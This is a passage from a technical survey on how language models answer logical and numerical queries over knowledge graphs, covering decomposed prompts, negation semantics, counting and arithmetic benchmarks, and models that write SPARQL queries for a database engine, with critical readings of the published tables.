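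Even a correctly placed "not" doesn't specify what a missing triple means. Answer set programming, a language for logic problems, therefore has two negation signs. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* that default negation holds when a fact is absent from the solution, while strong negation requires the opposite fact to be present. Default negation corresponds to the closed-world reading, which the graph benchmarks use but LARK's prompts don't mention.

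### One full prompt or several

Choudhary and Reddy compared LARK's decomposed prompts with a single full prompt for the whole query, and report that decomposition improved performance by 20% to 33%. Their own tables show smaller gains. These are the average MRR scores, with the gain calculated from the averages:

| Graph | Nine types without negation: full | Decomposed | Gain | Five types with negation: full | Decomposed | Gain |
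|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 48.7 | 51.3 | 5% | 17.7 | 19.4 | 10% |
| FB15k-237 | 38.1 | 41.1 | 8% | 9.4 | 11.1 | 18% |
| NELL995 | 36.8 | 39.8 | 8% | 10.8 | 12.7 | 18% |

Averaging the percentage gains of the nine query types instead gives 7%, 10% and 23%. The 23% is for NELL995, and it would be 8% without 2u queries, whose score rises from 8.3 to 20.1. None of these averages is close to 33%.

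The gains also vary by query type. On FB15k-237, decomposition adds 7.4 points on 2u, 7.2 on pi and 4.5 on ip, but only 0.9 on 2i and 3i and 0.3 on up. It adds nothing on 1p, where the two prompts are identical.

The large gain on 2u may come from a labelling mistake in the full prompt. That template defines sets E and F but then asks for the union of F and an undefined G. A model that followed this literally would return only F and miss every answer that meets just the first condition. The fault is milder in the 2i template, which correctly asks for the intersection of E and F but then explains it as the entities "present in both F and G". The labels would fit the pi template, which does define G, so they were probably copied from there. The decomposed prompts refer to earlier answers by placeholders and do not have this problem.

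Labels can't explain the gains on ip and pi, because their full prompts are correct. But decomposing a query changes more than the wording. A 2i query takes one model call in the full version and three in the decomposed version. Each of the three calls repeats the triples and covers one operation, and the model has to write down every intermediate answer before it continues. The extra computation, the shorter instructions or the written intermediate answers could each raise the score, even if "intersection" were described in the same words.

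A better control would put the decomposed questions, word for word, into one prompt and have the model write out each answer in turn. Comparing this control with the separate calls would show the effect of splitting the questions across calls. Comparing it with a corrected full prompt that also requires the intermediate sets in the answer would show the effect of the wording.

The scores may not all be reliable. For 2u queries on FB15k, the decomposed prompts have a Hits@3 of 92.7 and a Hits@10 of 84.7. Any answer among the first three is also among the first ten, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

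Zhang and colleagues attribute ROG's gain of about 25% to 35% on complex queries to decomposition. But they compare ROG with BetaE, which has no language model, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of decomposition.

### Names or IDs

LARK scored almost the same with names as with IDs, and Choudhary and Reddy conclude that IDs do no harm and can even help. But the names left room for fewer triples, which could have cancelled out any gain from making the questions easier. A fair test would give both versions the same triples.

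Other evidence suggests that names matter when the model has to match a question to the graph's vocabulary. In *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026), models translated ordinary questions into SPARQL from a description of the graph's contents. Accuracy was 62% with a compact description that kept the property names and 19% with one that replaced them. *Assessing SPARQL capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern. The leading models had little trouble with a small graph of an organisation, but when the graph used numbers instead of names, with a table to translate them, only Gemini 1.5 was almost perfect.

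LARK's prompts require no such matching, because the question and the triples use the same IDs. When no matching is needed, the meaning of the words seems to matter little. In *LogicSkills* (2026), models correctly judged the validity of arguments in 83.0% of cases when the problems were in English and 84.4% when they were in a version with invented words.

Meaningful names can also interfere with an operation. Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen (2024), in *SetLexSem Challenge*, gave Claude Haiku pairs of word sets. Its accuracy on intersections was 91% when each set had its own theme, such as mammals in one and vehicles in the other, but 50% when half the words were swapped so that both sets mixed the two themes. In one case, the sets had no word in common, but one contained "appearing" and the other "appearance", and the model returned "appearance". IDs avoid this kind of mistake, which is a reason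 to favor LARK's approach, although LARK's own test could not show this benefit.

### Solved examples

Solved examples in the prompt also describe the operators, by showing how to apply them. *CLR-Fact* compared prompts with four examples that gave only answers with prompts whose four examples also gave the reasoning steps. The scores are precision@10, in percent:

| Graph | Model | Negation: answers only | Negation: with steps | All questions: answers only | All questions: with steps |
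|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | GPT-3.5 | 10.64 | 24.33 | 23.36 | 28.33 |
| FB15k-237 | Text-Davinci-003 | 19.35 | 25.38 | 29.27 | 30.78 |
| PrimeKG | GPT-3.5 | 2.97 | 9.25 | 9.43 | 13.09 |
| PrimeKG | Text-Davinci-003 | 4.85 | 6.35 | 9.91 | 9.91 |

Scores on negation questions improved in all four cases. For Text-Davinci-003 on PrimeKG, small losses on the other three groups of questions cancelled the gain. Scores on projection questions hardly changed for GPT-3.5 on FB15k-237 (32.60 against 32.29), as would be expected if the steps mainly taught the model how to handle an unfamiliar operator.

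*CLR-Fact* also reports that the steps help more when a question combines more kinds of operator. For GPT-3.5 on FB15k-237, they lowered the score by 2.99 points on questions with one kind and raised it by 1.32, 10.75 and 14.90 points on those with two, three and four. This may be another form of the finding about negation, because none of the 15 query types with one or two kinds of operator includes negation, while nine of the 11 with three or four kinds do.

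The choice of examples matters as well. In a second experiment, the program turned each question into a vector and picked the two examples whose vectors were most similar to it. It chose from a pool with 1,000 questions for each of six basic query types. The table compares these with random examples and with the least similar ones:

| Graph | Model | Least similar | Random | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
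| FB15k-237 | GPT-3.5 | 22.10 | 24.73 | 27.12 |
| FB15k-237 | Text-Davinci-003 | 27.41 | 28.45 | 32.58 |
| PrimeKG | GPT-3.5 | 9.81 | 11.81 | 12.58 |
| PrimeKG | Text-Davinci-003 | 9.74 | 10.05 | 14.29 |

The paper reports a 12% to 25% improvement over random examples, averaged across the two models on each graph. On PrimeKG, the gains were 7% for GPT-3.5 and 42% for Text-Davinci-003.

Similar examples may help for reasons unrelated to logic. The vectors group questions mainly by the kind of answer, such as actors or genes, and only partly by query type. An example about a related film could show the model what kind of names to give, or even contain some of the correct answers. Separating these effects would require a test using examples with the same query type but unrelated subject matter.

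### The text form of the graph

The wording of the facts can matter as much as the wording of the question. In *Talk like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) turned small random graphs into text in nine ways and asked Google's PaLM models simple questions about them. The adjacency format lists the links as pairs, while the incident format lists each entity with everything linked to it. When PaLM 62B had to name all entities linked to a given one, its accuracy was 19.8% with the adjacency format and 53.8% with the incident format, which puts the whole answer in one place. Its accuracy was between 4.0% and 8.8% with formats that presented the links as friendships or co-authorships.

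No format was best at everything. On questions about whether a particular link exists, scores ranged from 39.6% for the incident format to 49.0% for a format that used character names from *Game of Thrones*. All nine formats scored below the 54% that a model could have reached by always answering no.

In a separate test, Fatemi and colleagues kept the text of the graph fixed and changed only the question. They asked either in graph terms, such as which nodes are connected to a given node, or in everyday terms, such as who a person's friends are. Listing everything linked to an entity is a projection, so this comparison varies the description of one operator. With the everyday wording, the accuracy of the small model PaLM 2 XXS rose from 1.6% to 11.4% on this task and from 42.8% to 60.8% on determining whether a link exists. PaLM 62B gained only 2.0 and 1.2 points on the same tasks. The everyday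 wording was better in 16 of 20 comparisons, but with worked examples it lowered PaLM 62B's accuracy on whether a link exists from 46.6% to 38.6%.

### Changing only the operator

No one appears to have published an experiment that changes only how the operators are described in multi-step graph queries, so the nearest evidence comes from simpler tasks.

*Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) used puzzles about number words, where the operators are normally unstated. "Twenty-three", for example, means twenty plus three. The experiment either left the operators out or showed them as familiar symbols, unfamiliar symbols or words. Familiar symbols such as "+" made the puzzles significantly easier, though the experiment used only ten puzzles, with five runs each.

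Akhbari and colleagues tested a task closer to graph queries, in which models applied an operation to two complete sets, so no facts were missing. Across seven models from 2023 and 2024, accuracy averaged 76.8% when the solved examples used formal language and 72.2% when they used plain language. The formal group had 6,400 more test settings, but this can't explain the gap, because even if the models had scored 100% on all the extra settings, the remaining formal ones would average 75.3%. Set size mattered far more, with accuracy falling from 90.4% for sets of two members to 54.4% for sets of 16.

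They also tried adding to the description of intersection that the answer could be an empty set. This is useful because in their error analysis, about 99% of the wrong intersections were cases where the sets had nothing in common but the model still named something. For sets of numbers, the addition raised accuracy from 80.6% to 84.9% when the prompt had no solved examples. With examples, it changed accuracy by about one percentage point in either direction.

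The wording of a negation can affect the accuracy of newer models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. Accuracy was 52.3% on questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", and 33.6% when the same questions used "not correct" and "not valid" instead. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8%, while its share of "yes" answers rose from 10.0% to 66.4%.

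This may not be a failure of logic. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Ada was there?" often invites agreement, so a person might well say yes. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity. Their result shows that a small change in a negated question can reverse a recent model's answers. But a request for "people who did not act in B" is not ambiguous in this way, so the effect may not be the same size for such queries.

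Operators can also be described in code. In *Assessing SPARQL capabilities of Large Language Models*, models read a SPARQL query and worked out its result themselves. About 75% of the answers were perfect and about 10% were simply wrong. The wrong answers were often to questions that required counting. The paper did not include a version in words for comparison.

Ibragimov, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2025), in *On the logical skills of large language models*, offer the best design for a cleaner experiment. They write the same logical statements in several notations, including symbols and words, and ask language models whether each is true. Each statement is a claim that sets exist with certain relations between them, for example that X is a member of Y and Y is a subset of X. It is false exactly when the relations form a loop that includes "is a member of" or "is a strict subset of". A program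 can therefore generate any number of statements with known answers, and the answers do not depend on the notation.

A version for graph queries would keep the triples and their order, the names, the solved examples, the number of calls and the answer format the same, and would change only the text for the operator. If E is the set of people who acted in A and F the set who acted in B, the options for negation include:

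| Description | Text |
|---|---|
| Symbols | E \ F |
| Technical term | the set difference of E and F |
| Definition | everyone who is in E and not in F |
| Code | E.difference(F) |

Each kind of description would need several wordings, since a single awkward sentence could decide the result. Logically equivalent formulas can also produce different sentences. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) gives the example of "or" and "if not, then", which lead to different questions. Before the test, people who had not seen the queries could translate the wordings back into formulas, and a symbolic engine could check that the formulas return the reference answers. This check would have caught LARK's negation error. The queries should also include cases like that of Ada, Ben and Cara, where each likely misreading leads to a different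 answer.

Because every query appears in every version, the analysis can concentrate on the queries where two versions differ. Suppose that, of 1,000 queries, a model gets 60 right only with the definition and 40 right only with the symbols. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, calculates

(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4

which is just above the usual threshold of 3.84 for a 5% significance level. So with 1,000 queries, a difference of two percentage points would be barely detectable. Running each version both as one prompt and as a series of calls, with reasoning on and off, would then show whether the wording still matters once a model has room to work through the steps.

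## Counting, arithmetic and comparison over structured facts

Intersection, union and negation return a set of entities. A numerical query then counts the set, adds up or averages numbers attached to its members, or compares those numbers. Any mistake in the set can carry over into the result, and it is hard to tell from a single number what went wrong.

Answering "How many of film A's actors were born after 1975?" takes four steps on the film graph. A projection from A gives the actors {Ada, Ben, Cara}, and looking up their birth years gives 1970, 1980 and 1985. Comparing each year with 1975 leaves {Ben, Cara}, and counting them gives 2. The table shows how mistakes affect this count and two related answers, the average and the latest birth year in the set.

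| Mistake | Resulting set | Count | Average year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ben, Cara | 2 | 1982.5 | 1985 |
| Misses Cara | Ben | 1 | 1980 | 1980 |
| Misses Ada | Ben, Cara | 2 | 1982.5 | 1985 |
| Misses Ben and wrongly keeps Ada | Ada, Cara | 2 | 1977.5 | 1985 |

Missing Cara changes all three answers, but missing Ada changes none because her birth year would have excluded her anyway. In the last row, two mistakes cancel out in the count but not in the average. Scoring only the count can be harsher or more lenient than scoring the set. The set {Ben} has an F1 of 0.67 but gives the wrong count, while {Ada, Cara} has an F1 of 0.5 and gives the right one.

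Exact counts also become harder as sets grow. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of finding each matching entity, independently of the others, and never adds a wrong one. It will count five entities correctly 77% of the time, but 20 entities only 36% of the time.

### Counting links in a graph

*KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models count when the facts are in the prompt. Each question comes with 200 triples from a Wikidata graph about historical countries, and answers are scored by exact match. The benchmark has five tasks with 100 questions each, and every question has a second version that replaces the countries' names with invented ones. The scores are averages over seven models and five text formats.

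| Task | What the model has to find | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple retrieval | Whether a given triple is in the graph | 0.862 | 0.851 |
| Aggregation by relation | How many links of one type an entity has in one direction | 0.423 | 0.420 |
| Aggregation of neighbour properties | How many of an entity's direct neighbours have an outgoing link of a given type | 0.443 | 0.432 |
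| Highest degree | Which entity has the most incoming, outgoing or total links | 0.124 | 0.155 |
| Shortest path | The shortest chain of links between two entities | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| All tasks | | 0.385 | 0.383 |

The five formats contain the same triples. The edge list has one triple per line, while YAML and JSON group an entity's links under its name. RDF Turtle and JSON-LD, two standard formats for exchanging graph data, refer to entities and relations by codes and define the names separately, which makes the prompts much longer. These are the averages with real names:

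| Format | Tokens per prompt | Triple retrieval | By relation | Neighbour properties | Highest degree | Shortest path | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge list | 2,645 | 0.927 | 0.436 | 0.499 | 0.144 | 0.054 | 0.412 |
| JSON | 4,505 | 0.907 | 0.481 | 0.529 | 0.123 | 0.053 | 0.419 |
| YAML | 2,903 | 0.897 | 0.457 | 0.511 | 0.107 | 0.057 | 0.406 |
| RDF Turtle | 8,171 | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.356 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.349 |
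| JSON-LD | 13,503 | 0.786 | 0.376 | 0.323 | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.342 |

With RDF Turtle, the seven models' average score falls from 0.79 for retrieving a triple to 0.36 for aggregating by relation and 0.13 for finding the most connected entity. These scores are not directly comparable, because half of the retrieval questions have the answer yes and half no, so a model that guesses would score 0.5, whereas a guess rarely identifies the most connected entity. Models also differed widely at finding the most connected entity: Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.59, and the other six averaged 0.05.

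Accuracy on aggregation by relation falls sharply as the number of links to count grows. The models were right more than 80% of the time with one link, more than half the time with up to four, and only about 10% of the time with more than four. The average accuracy of 0.42 therefore depends on the mix of small and large counts in the test.

The two-step task on neighbour properties should be harder than counting one entity's links, but its average is slightly higher. With the edge list, the very small Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.43 on this task, almost the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.44), although it was barely better than chance at finding a triple (0.56). The average is probably higher because many of the answers are the same small number, which a model can guess. The score of a system that always gives the most common number would show how much of the 0.44 average reflects counting.

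The position of the facts matters too, as it did in the tests by Fatemi and colleagues. All five formats place an entity's outgoing links together but scatter its incoming links, and models found the entity with the most outgoing links more easily than the one with the most incoming links. Comparisons between formats need some caution because the example prompts that Markowitz and colleagues print swap two introductions, describing the edge list as JSON and the JSON version as a list of edges. If the experiment used these prompts, both formats might have scored higher with the right introductions.

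The shortest-path scores partly reflect whether models followed the required answer format. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0 in every format, but some models, including Claude, wrote out their reasoning instead of answering as required, and did better under more flexible scoring. Claude also often answered that no path existed.

Invented names changed the overall average by only 0.002, so it is unlikely that remembered facts about the countries contributed much to the models' scores, or that unfamiliar names caused most of their errors. Memory may still have had some effect. Claude's average on the highest-degree task rose from 0.396 to 0.490 with invented names, perhaps because real names had led it to guess a well-known country, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's average on shortest paths fell from 0.104 to 0.026. Memory was also of little use in this test because the 200 triples are only a sample. A model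 that knows how many countries border France can't work out from that how many of those borders are in the prompt.

### Counting in newer models

The seven models date from 2024, and later ones count short lists much better. In *The Position Curse* (2026), models counted lists of up to 20 items. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was right 78% of the time, the 4-billion version 96% and the 9-billion version 100%. The models had to count every item in the list, so they didn't have to decide which items qualified.

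*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) adds this step by scattering up to 20 target items through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Without reasoning, accuracy dropped sharply as the number of targets grew, even in short passages. With reasoning, accuracy stayed high for larger counts but still fell when many targets were spread through a long passage.

A model can also give a wrong count when its internal state contains the correct one. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) describes a linear formula that estimates the length of a word list from the internal state of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The estimate was right at least 75% of the time at every length tested, while the model's own answers were right at most 25% of the time at some odd lengths.

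Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how far 205 models could count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. In the 77 models tested both with and without reasoning, reasoning did not change the median limit, although it used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that the notes a model writes while reasoning don't help because it cannot match a note to a particular item when all the items are identical.

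This explanation suggests that models may be able to count the results of graph queries, because triples differ from one another and a model can write down each match and number it. The limits matter more for models that answer immediately. When Dai and Fan mixed the target items with others, six open models that answered without reasoning were right 10% to 48% of the time, even for counts well within their limits.

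Models still struggle with long inputs when they have to judge each item before counting it. *Oolong* (2025) requires a model to classify many short texts and then answer questions about the totals. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's performance on these questions begins to decline at about 40,000 tokens. The sample is small, with ten questions each on counts, users and dates.

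### Comparing two remembered numbers

In the film example, the query includes one of the numbers to compare, 1975. A question such as "Is Ben older than Cara?" includes neither number, so a model working from memory has to recall both birth years before comparing them.

Panas, Seth and Belle (2024), in *Can Large Language Models put 2 and 2 together?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for numerical facts, such as how many legs a bird has or wheels a tricycle has. They separately asked whether one such number was less than, equal to or greater than another. The test has 6,003 comparisons, and always choosing the most common answer would score 37%. All figures are percentages of questions, and the last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

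| Model and prompt | Both facts right | Comparison right | All three right | Comparison right when both facts are right | Comparison right when a fact is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one example | 66.0 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 46 | 47 |
| GPT-4, no example | 67.6 | 58.5 | 41.7 | 62 | 52 |
| GPT-4, one example | 75.1 | 55.2 | 42.2 | 56 | 52 |

Even when the models got both facts right, their comparisons were right only about half the time, about as often as when they didn't know the facts. If they had compared the numbers they gave, they should have been right almost every time. In GPT-4's best setting, only 63.1% of its comparisons followed from the two numbers it had given.

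Panas and colleagues conclude that language models are in effect large statistical search engines and do not genuinely reason. The experiment is too narrow to support this. It covers two models, which only had to fill in a missing word and were not told to write down the numbers first. Many of the questions are odd, such as those about the number of wheels on a sparrow, and the models often failed to answer zero. The wording also interfered, since the prompt without an example put the missing word before "than", and neither model ever answered "same".

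El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, found evidence that models use stored numbers in comparisons. They selected people and places whose birth year, death year or latitude Llama 3 8B could state correctly, then asked it yes-or-no questions comparing pairs of them. With the best of ten prompts, the model was right 75.6% of the time on birth years, 74.8% on death years and 56.0% on latitudes. With the worst prompts, accuracy on birth and death years fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

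The researchers then looked for a direction in the model's internal state that corresponded to the birth year. Shifting the state along this direction changed the model's answers to comparisons far more often than shifting it in a random direction. The effect was similar for death years but weak for latitudes, where the model's accuracy was close to chance. So a small model can use a stored number without writing it down, but even with the best prompt it gets about a quarter of year comparisons wrong.

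### Arithmetic with the numbers given

Comparison is much easier when the numbers are in the prompt. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on nine numerical tasks, with 500 problems per task, in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, first published in October 2025. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, and the lists contained two to five numbers. The table shows how often GPT-5's answers were exactly right at the minimal and high reasoning settings, and its average token use at the high setting.

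| Task | Minimal reasoning (%) | High reasoning (%) | Tokens at high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest number | 98.8 | 100.0 | 585 |
| Sorting | 98.4 | 99.8 | 669 |
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6 | 98.4 | 3,779 |
| Mean | 33.2 | 73.8 | 3,613 |
| Multiplication | 14.2 | 97.8 | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6 | 91.4 | 16,165 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8 | 34.4 | 19,709 |
| Powers and roots | 2.4 | 46.8 | 28,086 |

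Models were nearly perfect at finding the largest number and sorting, even with minimal reasoning. Reasoning had its largest effect on multiplication and division, but it used thousands of tokens for a single calculation and helped some models less than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro used an average of 11,901 tokens per multiplication and was exactly right only 42.2% of the time. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use a calculator but could not check whether the commercial models used one anyway, so they treat the commercial models' scores as upper limits.

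This test requires more numerical precision than most graph queries do. Birth years, for example, have four digits, and an average that is wrong only in its fifteenth digit would be good enough. GPT-5 with high reasoning got only 73.8% of means exactly right, but it scored 96.1% on a measure of how many leading digits were correct. The test is easier than most graph queries in another respect, because a query may require the model to find hundreds of values before averaging them.

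### Estimating a missing number

Graphs often lack numbers as well as links. *ChainsFormer* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) estimates a missing number from known ones elsewhere in the graph. To estimate a person's birth year, it follows random paths of up to three links and collects 2,048 that end at a known number, such as a sibling's birth year or a film's release date. It keeps the 256 most relevant paths, multiplies each known number by a factor learned for that kind of path, and takes a weighted average of the results. It estimated the director Francis Ford Coppola's birth year as 1934.8, while the true value is 1939.3.

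Zhao and colleagues compared ChainsFormer with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on two graphs. The scores are average errors, with each kind of number rescaled from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| System | YAGO15K | FB15K-237 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0571 | 0.0496 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0239 | 0.0341 |
| ChainsFormer | 0.0160 | 0.0252 |

ChainsFormer's error is 33% lower than GPT-4 Turbo's on YAGO15K and 26% lower on FB15K-237. But the GPT models received only the paths and the known numbers, without the names of the entities, so that they could not recall facts such as a famous person's birth year. They also had no training for the task, whereas ChainsFormer had trained on 80% of the numbers in each graph. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a language model would do if it had the names.

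It also doesn't measure exact arithmetic, because the task is to estimate. Even a close estimate can make a count wrong. On FB15K-237, ChainsFormer's birth-year estimates are off by about 14 years on average. If Cara's birth year were missing from the film graph, an error of that size could put it at 1971, and the number of film A's actors born after 1975 would fall from 2 to 1.

### Leaving the calculation to a program

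A program can do the counting when exact answers are needed. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) gets the reference answers to its counting questions by running a SPARQL query over the whole graph, since the part shown to the model may lack some of the entities to count. However, it leaves these questions out of its main benchmark, on the grounds that a language model can typically count the entities once it has all the relevant paths.

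In *TableRouter*, Bolourani, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption on tables. They asked each model 45 questions (41 counts and four sums), first with every row it needed, then with the same rows plus statistics that a program had computed from them.

| Model | Rows only (%) | Rows and statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.7 | 93.3 |

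The rows are the same, so the gains cannot come from finding more facts. The added statistics may contain the answer itself, so the gains show the benefit of having a program calculate it, not an improvement in the models' arithmetic. Even with these statistics, Qwen2.5-7B got one question in five wrong. The assumption that a model can do the counting holds much better for Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size, than for the other two models. Its gain of 6.7 points amounts to only three questions.

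The full TableRouter system determines what to calculate by extracting conditions from the wording of the question. It then computes statistics over the whole table and passes them to the model. On 299 questions about tables with at least 10,000 rows, Qwen2.5-7B answered 35.8% correctly with TableRouter and 16.4% with the best competing method. However, statistics can also replace details that a question needs. On a benchmark of simple lookups, a version that used statistics more readily scored 64.0%, compared with 79.8% for one that supplied only rows and column summaries.

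Other systems let the model write the program. *SleuthBench* (2026) gives six recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a Python tool for analysing tables of 1,000 rows and does not put the table in the prompt. It justifies this by citing 2024 studies in which language models were unreliable even at looking up single cells. Because every model has the tool, the benchmark can't measure how much the tool helps the newer ones.

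*TopBench* (2026) compares answers with and without code on table questions that require a prediction. Code helped GPT-5.2 on one type of question, but it made some results worse because the model tried to look up a value that it should have predicted. When working from text alone, Qwen3-Thinking often got stuck in repetitive loops, which used up its context window in more than half of the cases.

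Accuracy also depends on how the data reaches the program. If the facts are only in the prompt, the model must copy them into its code before the program can count them. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence of identical items into a tool call, and both began to make mistakes after a few hundred items. Distinct triples may be easier to copy, but a program that reads them directly from a file or database avoids the problem.

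## Language models that pass the query to a search or database engine

A program can handle the logic of a query as well as the arithmetic. In LARK, the language model performs every operation, while other systems pass some operations to a search or database engine. The table shows four ways to divide the work, using "Who acted in A but not in B?" as the example where it fits.

| Design | What the model does | What the program does | What accuracy mainly measures |
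|---|---|---|---|
| Query writing | Writes the question as a formal query | Executes the query | Translation |
| Navigation | Asks for the links of A and of B, then compares the lists | Looks up the links | Choice of lookups, and execution of the logic by the model |
| Judging facts | Names the people who probably acted in each film, or rates each person | Combines the names or ratings | Judgement of single facts |
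| Choosing paths | Picks the chain of relations that fits the question | Finds and ranks the chains | Choice among candidates |

### Writing the query

Without the lines that define the graph's vocabulary, the question looks like this in SPARQL:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?person WHERE {
  ?person :actedIn :A .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?person :actedIn :B }
}
```

The second line finds everyone who acted in A, and the third removes anyone who also acted in B. The engine returns Ben and Cara. To get the count instead, the model would replace "DISTINCT ?person" with "(COUNT(DISTINCT ?person) AS ?n)", and the engine would return 2.

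The engine handles the negation correctly, but it also runs a mistranslated query exactly as written. If the model wrote a query for people linked to B by some relation other than "acted in", which is how LARK's prompts word the negation, the engine would return Ada and Ben. A wrong query can also return the right answer. For "Who acted in B or directed it?", a query that omits the acting half still returns Ada and Ben, because Ada did both.

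To write a query, a model has to find the right entities and relations in the graph and then arrange them correctly. Chakraborty (2024), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs Using Large Language Models*, measured how much the first step matters. On LC-QuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikidata, GPT-3.5 got 17.89% right when it had to find the entities itself and 56.98% when the prompt supplied them. Wikidata refers to entities by codes, so a model can understand a question and still write a useless query. On KQA Pro, whose queries use names instead of codes, supplying the entities raised the score only from 71.85% to 72.90%. The names may not be the only reason for the small gain, since many of KQA Pro's test answers also occur in its training questions, from which Chakraborty drew the examples in the prompts. The scoring was also lenient, since an answer needed only one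 correct entity to count as right.

### A contest on a public and a private graph

AKSW's *Second International TEXT2SPARQL Challenge* (2026) compared systems that translate questions into SPARQL. It used DBpedia, a large public graph, and a graph of a company's internal knowledge, with 50 questions on each. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026), in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge*, report the results for all eight entries, including their own, SPARQL-LLM. The scores are F1, in percent:

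| System | DBpedia, English | DBpedia, Spanish | Corporate, English | Corporate, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQL-LLM | 71.9 | 78.1 | 85.1 | 81.0 |
| ARUQULA, version 1 | 61.4 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 62.3 |
| ARUQULA, version 2 | 25.4 | 22.0 | 19.4 | 11.5 |
| ARUQULA, version 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.8 | 38.3 |
| GRASP | 33.0 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 48.9 |
| Liber AI, version 1 | 32.4 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 35.1 |
| Liber AI, version 2 | 31.3 | 23.6 | 17.2 | 23.9 |
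| IRIS | 29.0 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 14.6 |

In SPARQL-LLM, GPT-5.2 writes the query after a program adds similar solved questions and a description of the graph's vocabulary to the prompt. Several other systems let the model explore the graph step by step, which can take dozens of tool calls per question. SPARQL-LLM's model calls for the contest cost less than $3 in total.

SPARQL-LLM did better on the company's private graph than on the public one, although the model could not have learned the company's facts from its training text. It probably did better because the private graph has only 13 entity types and 30 properties, which leaves fewer ways to pick the wrong one. These scores are therefore better evidence of how well the model translates questions into queries than a closed-book score is.

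GRASP made a different kind of error. On the English corporate questions, it found 80% of the correct answers, close to SPARQL-LLM's 85%, but only 44% of the answers it returned were correct. A query that omits a condition would produce this pattern.

The contest compares complete systems that use different models and examples, so it doesn't show why SPARQL-LLM led. With so few questions, its lead of 10.5 points on DBpedia in English amounts to about five questions at most. The examples may also have helped more than they would in ordinary use. For DBpedia, Smeros and colleagues took them from the previous year's contest and from two older collections, QALD and LC-QuAD. *First International TEXT2SPARQL Challenge* (Tramp, 2025) reports that the organisers generated the previous year's DBpedia questions from earlier versions of the same two collections. If they built the 2026 questions in a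 similar way, some examples could closely resemble the test questions.

The reference queries can also be wrong, whether people or programs write them. Tramp reports that only 35 of the 200 queries generated for the 2025 DBpedia set returned proper results at first. The organisers repaired another 65 and reviewed all 100 that they kept. Without such repairs, a correct translation would count as an error.

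### The biomedical test

Sarabadani and colleagues tested the same models with and without an engine. With the engine, a model wrote a query in SPARQL or in Cypher, the language of the graph database Neo4j, and a program ran it on one or more of five biomedical graphs. Without the engine, the model answered from memory. The table shows exact match in percent.

| Model | Single-step: engine | Single-step: memory | Multi-step: engine | Multi-step: memory | Combined parts: engine | Combined parts: memory |
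|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95 | 92 | 88 | 80 | 85 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 90 | 88 | 72 | 68 | 70 | 65 |
| Llama 3 | 88 | 85 | 55 | 55 | 50 | 52 |
| Qwen | 86 | 83 | 54 | 54 | 48 | 50 |
| BioGPT | 80 | 78 | 45 | 40 | 42 | 38 |

The engine raised GPT-5.1's score on multi-step questions from 80% to 88% but did not improve the scores of Llama 3 or Qwen. An engine helps only if the model can write a correct query, and weaker models often wrote queries that ran but returned the wrong result. For GPT-5.1, 96% of the queries were valid and 91% returned the same result as the reference query. For BioGPT, a model specialised in biomedical text, the figures were 89% and 63%.

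Some errors seem to arise in the step that turns the engine's result into an answer. Gemini's queries returned the right result for 86% of all questions, but its final answers were right about 78% of the time, averaged over the three groups.

These figures come from a test of only 150 questions, 70 of them multi-step, so GPT-5.1's gain of eight points amounts to about six questions. Neither its 78% from memory nor its 88% corresponds to a whole number of questions. The paper includes no example question and doesn't report the sizes of the Llama and Qwen models or how much of each graph's vocabulary the prompts contained. It concludes that the engine reduces invented facts, but reports rates of invention only for the models without the engine, from 7% for GPT-5.1 to 30% for BioGPT.

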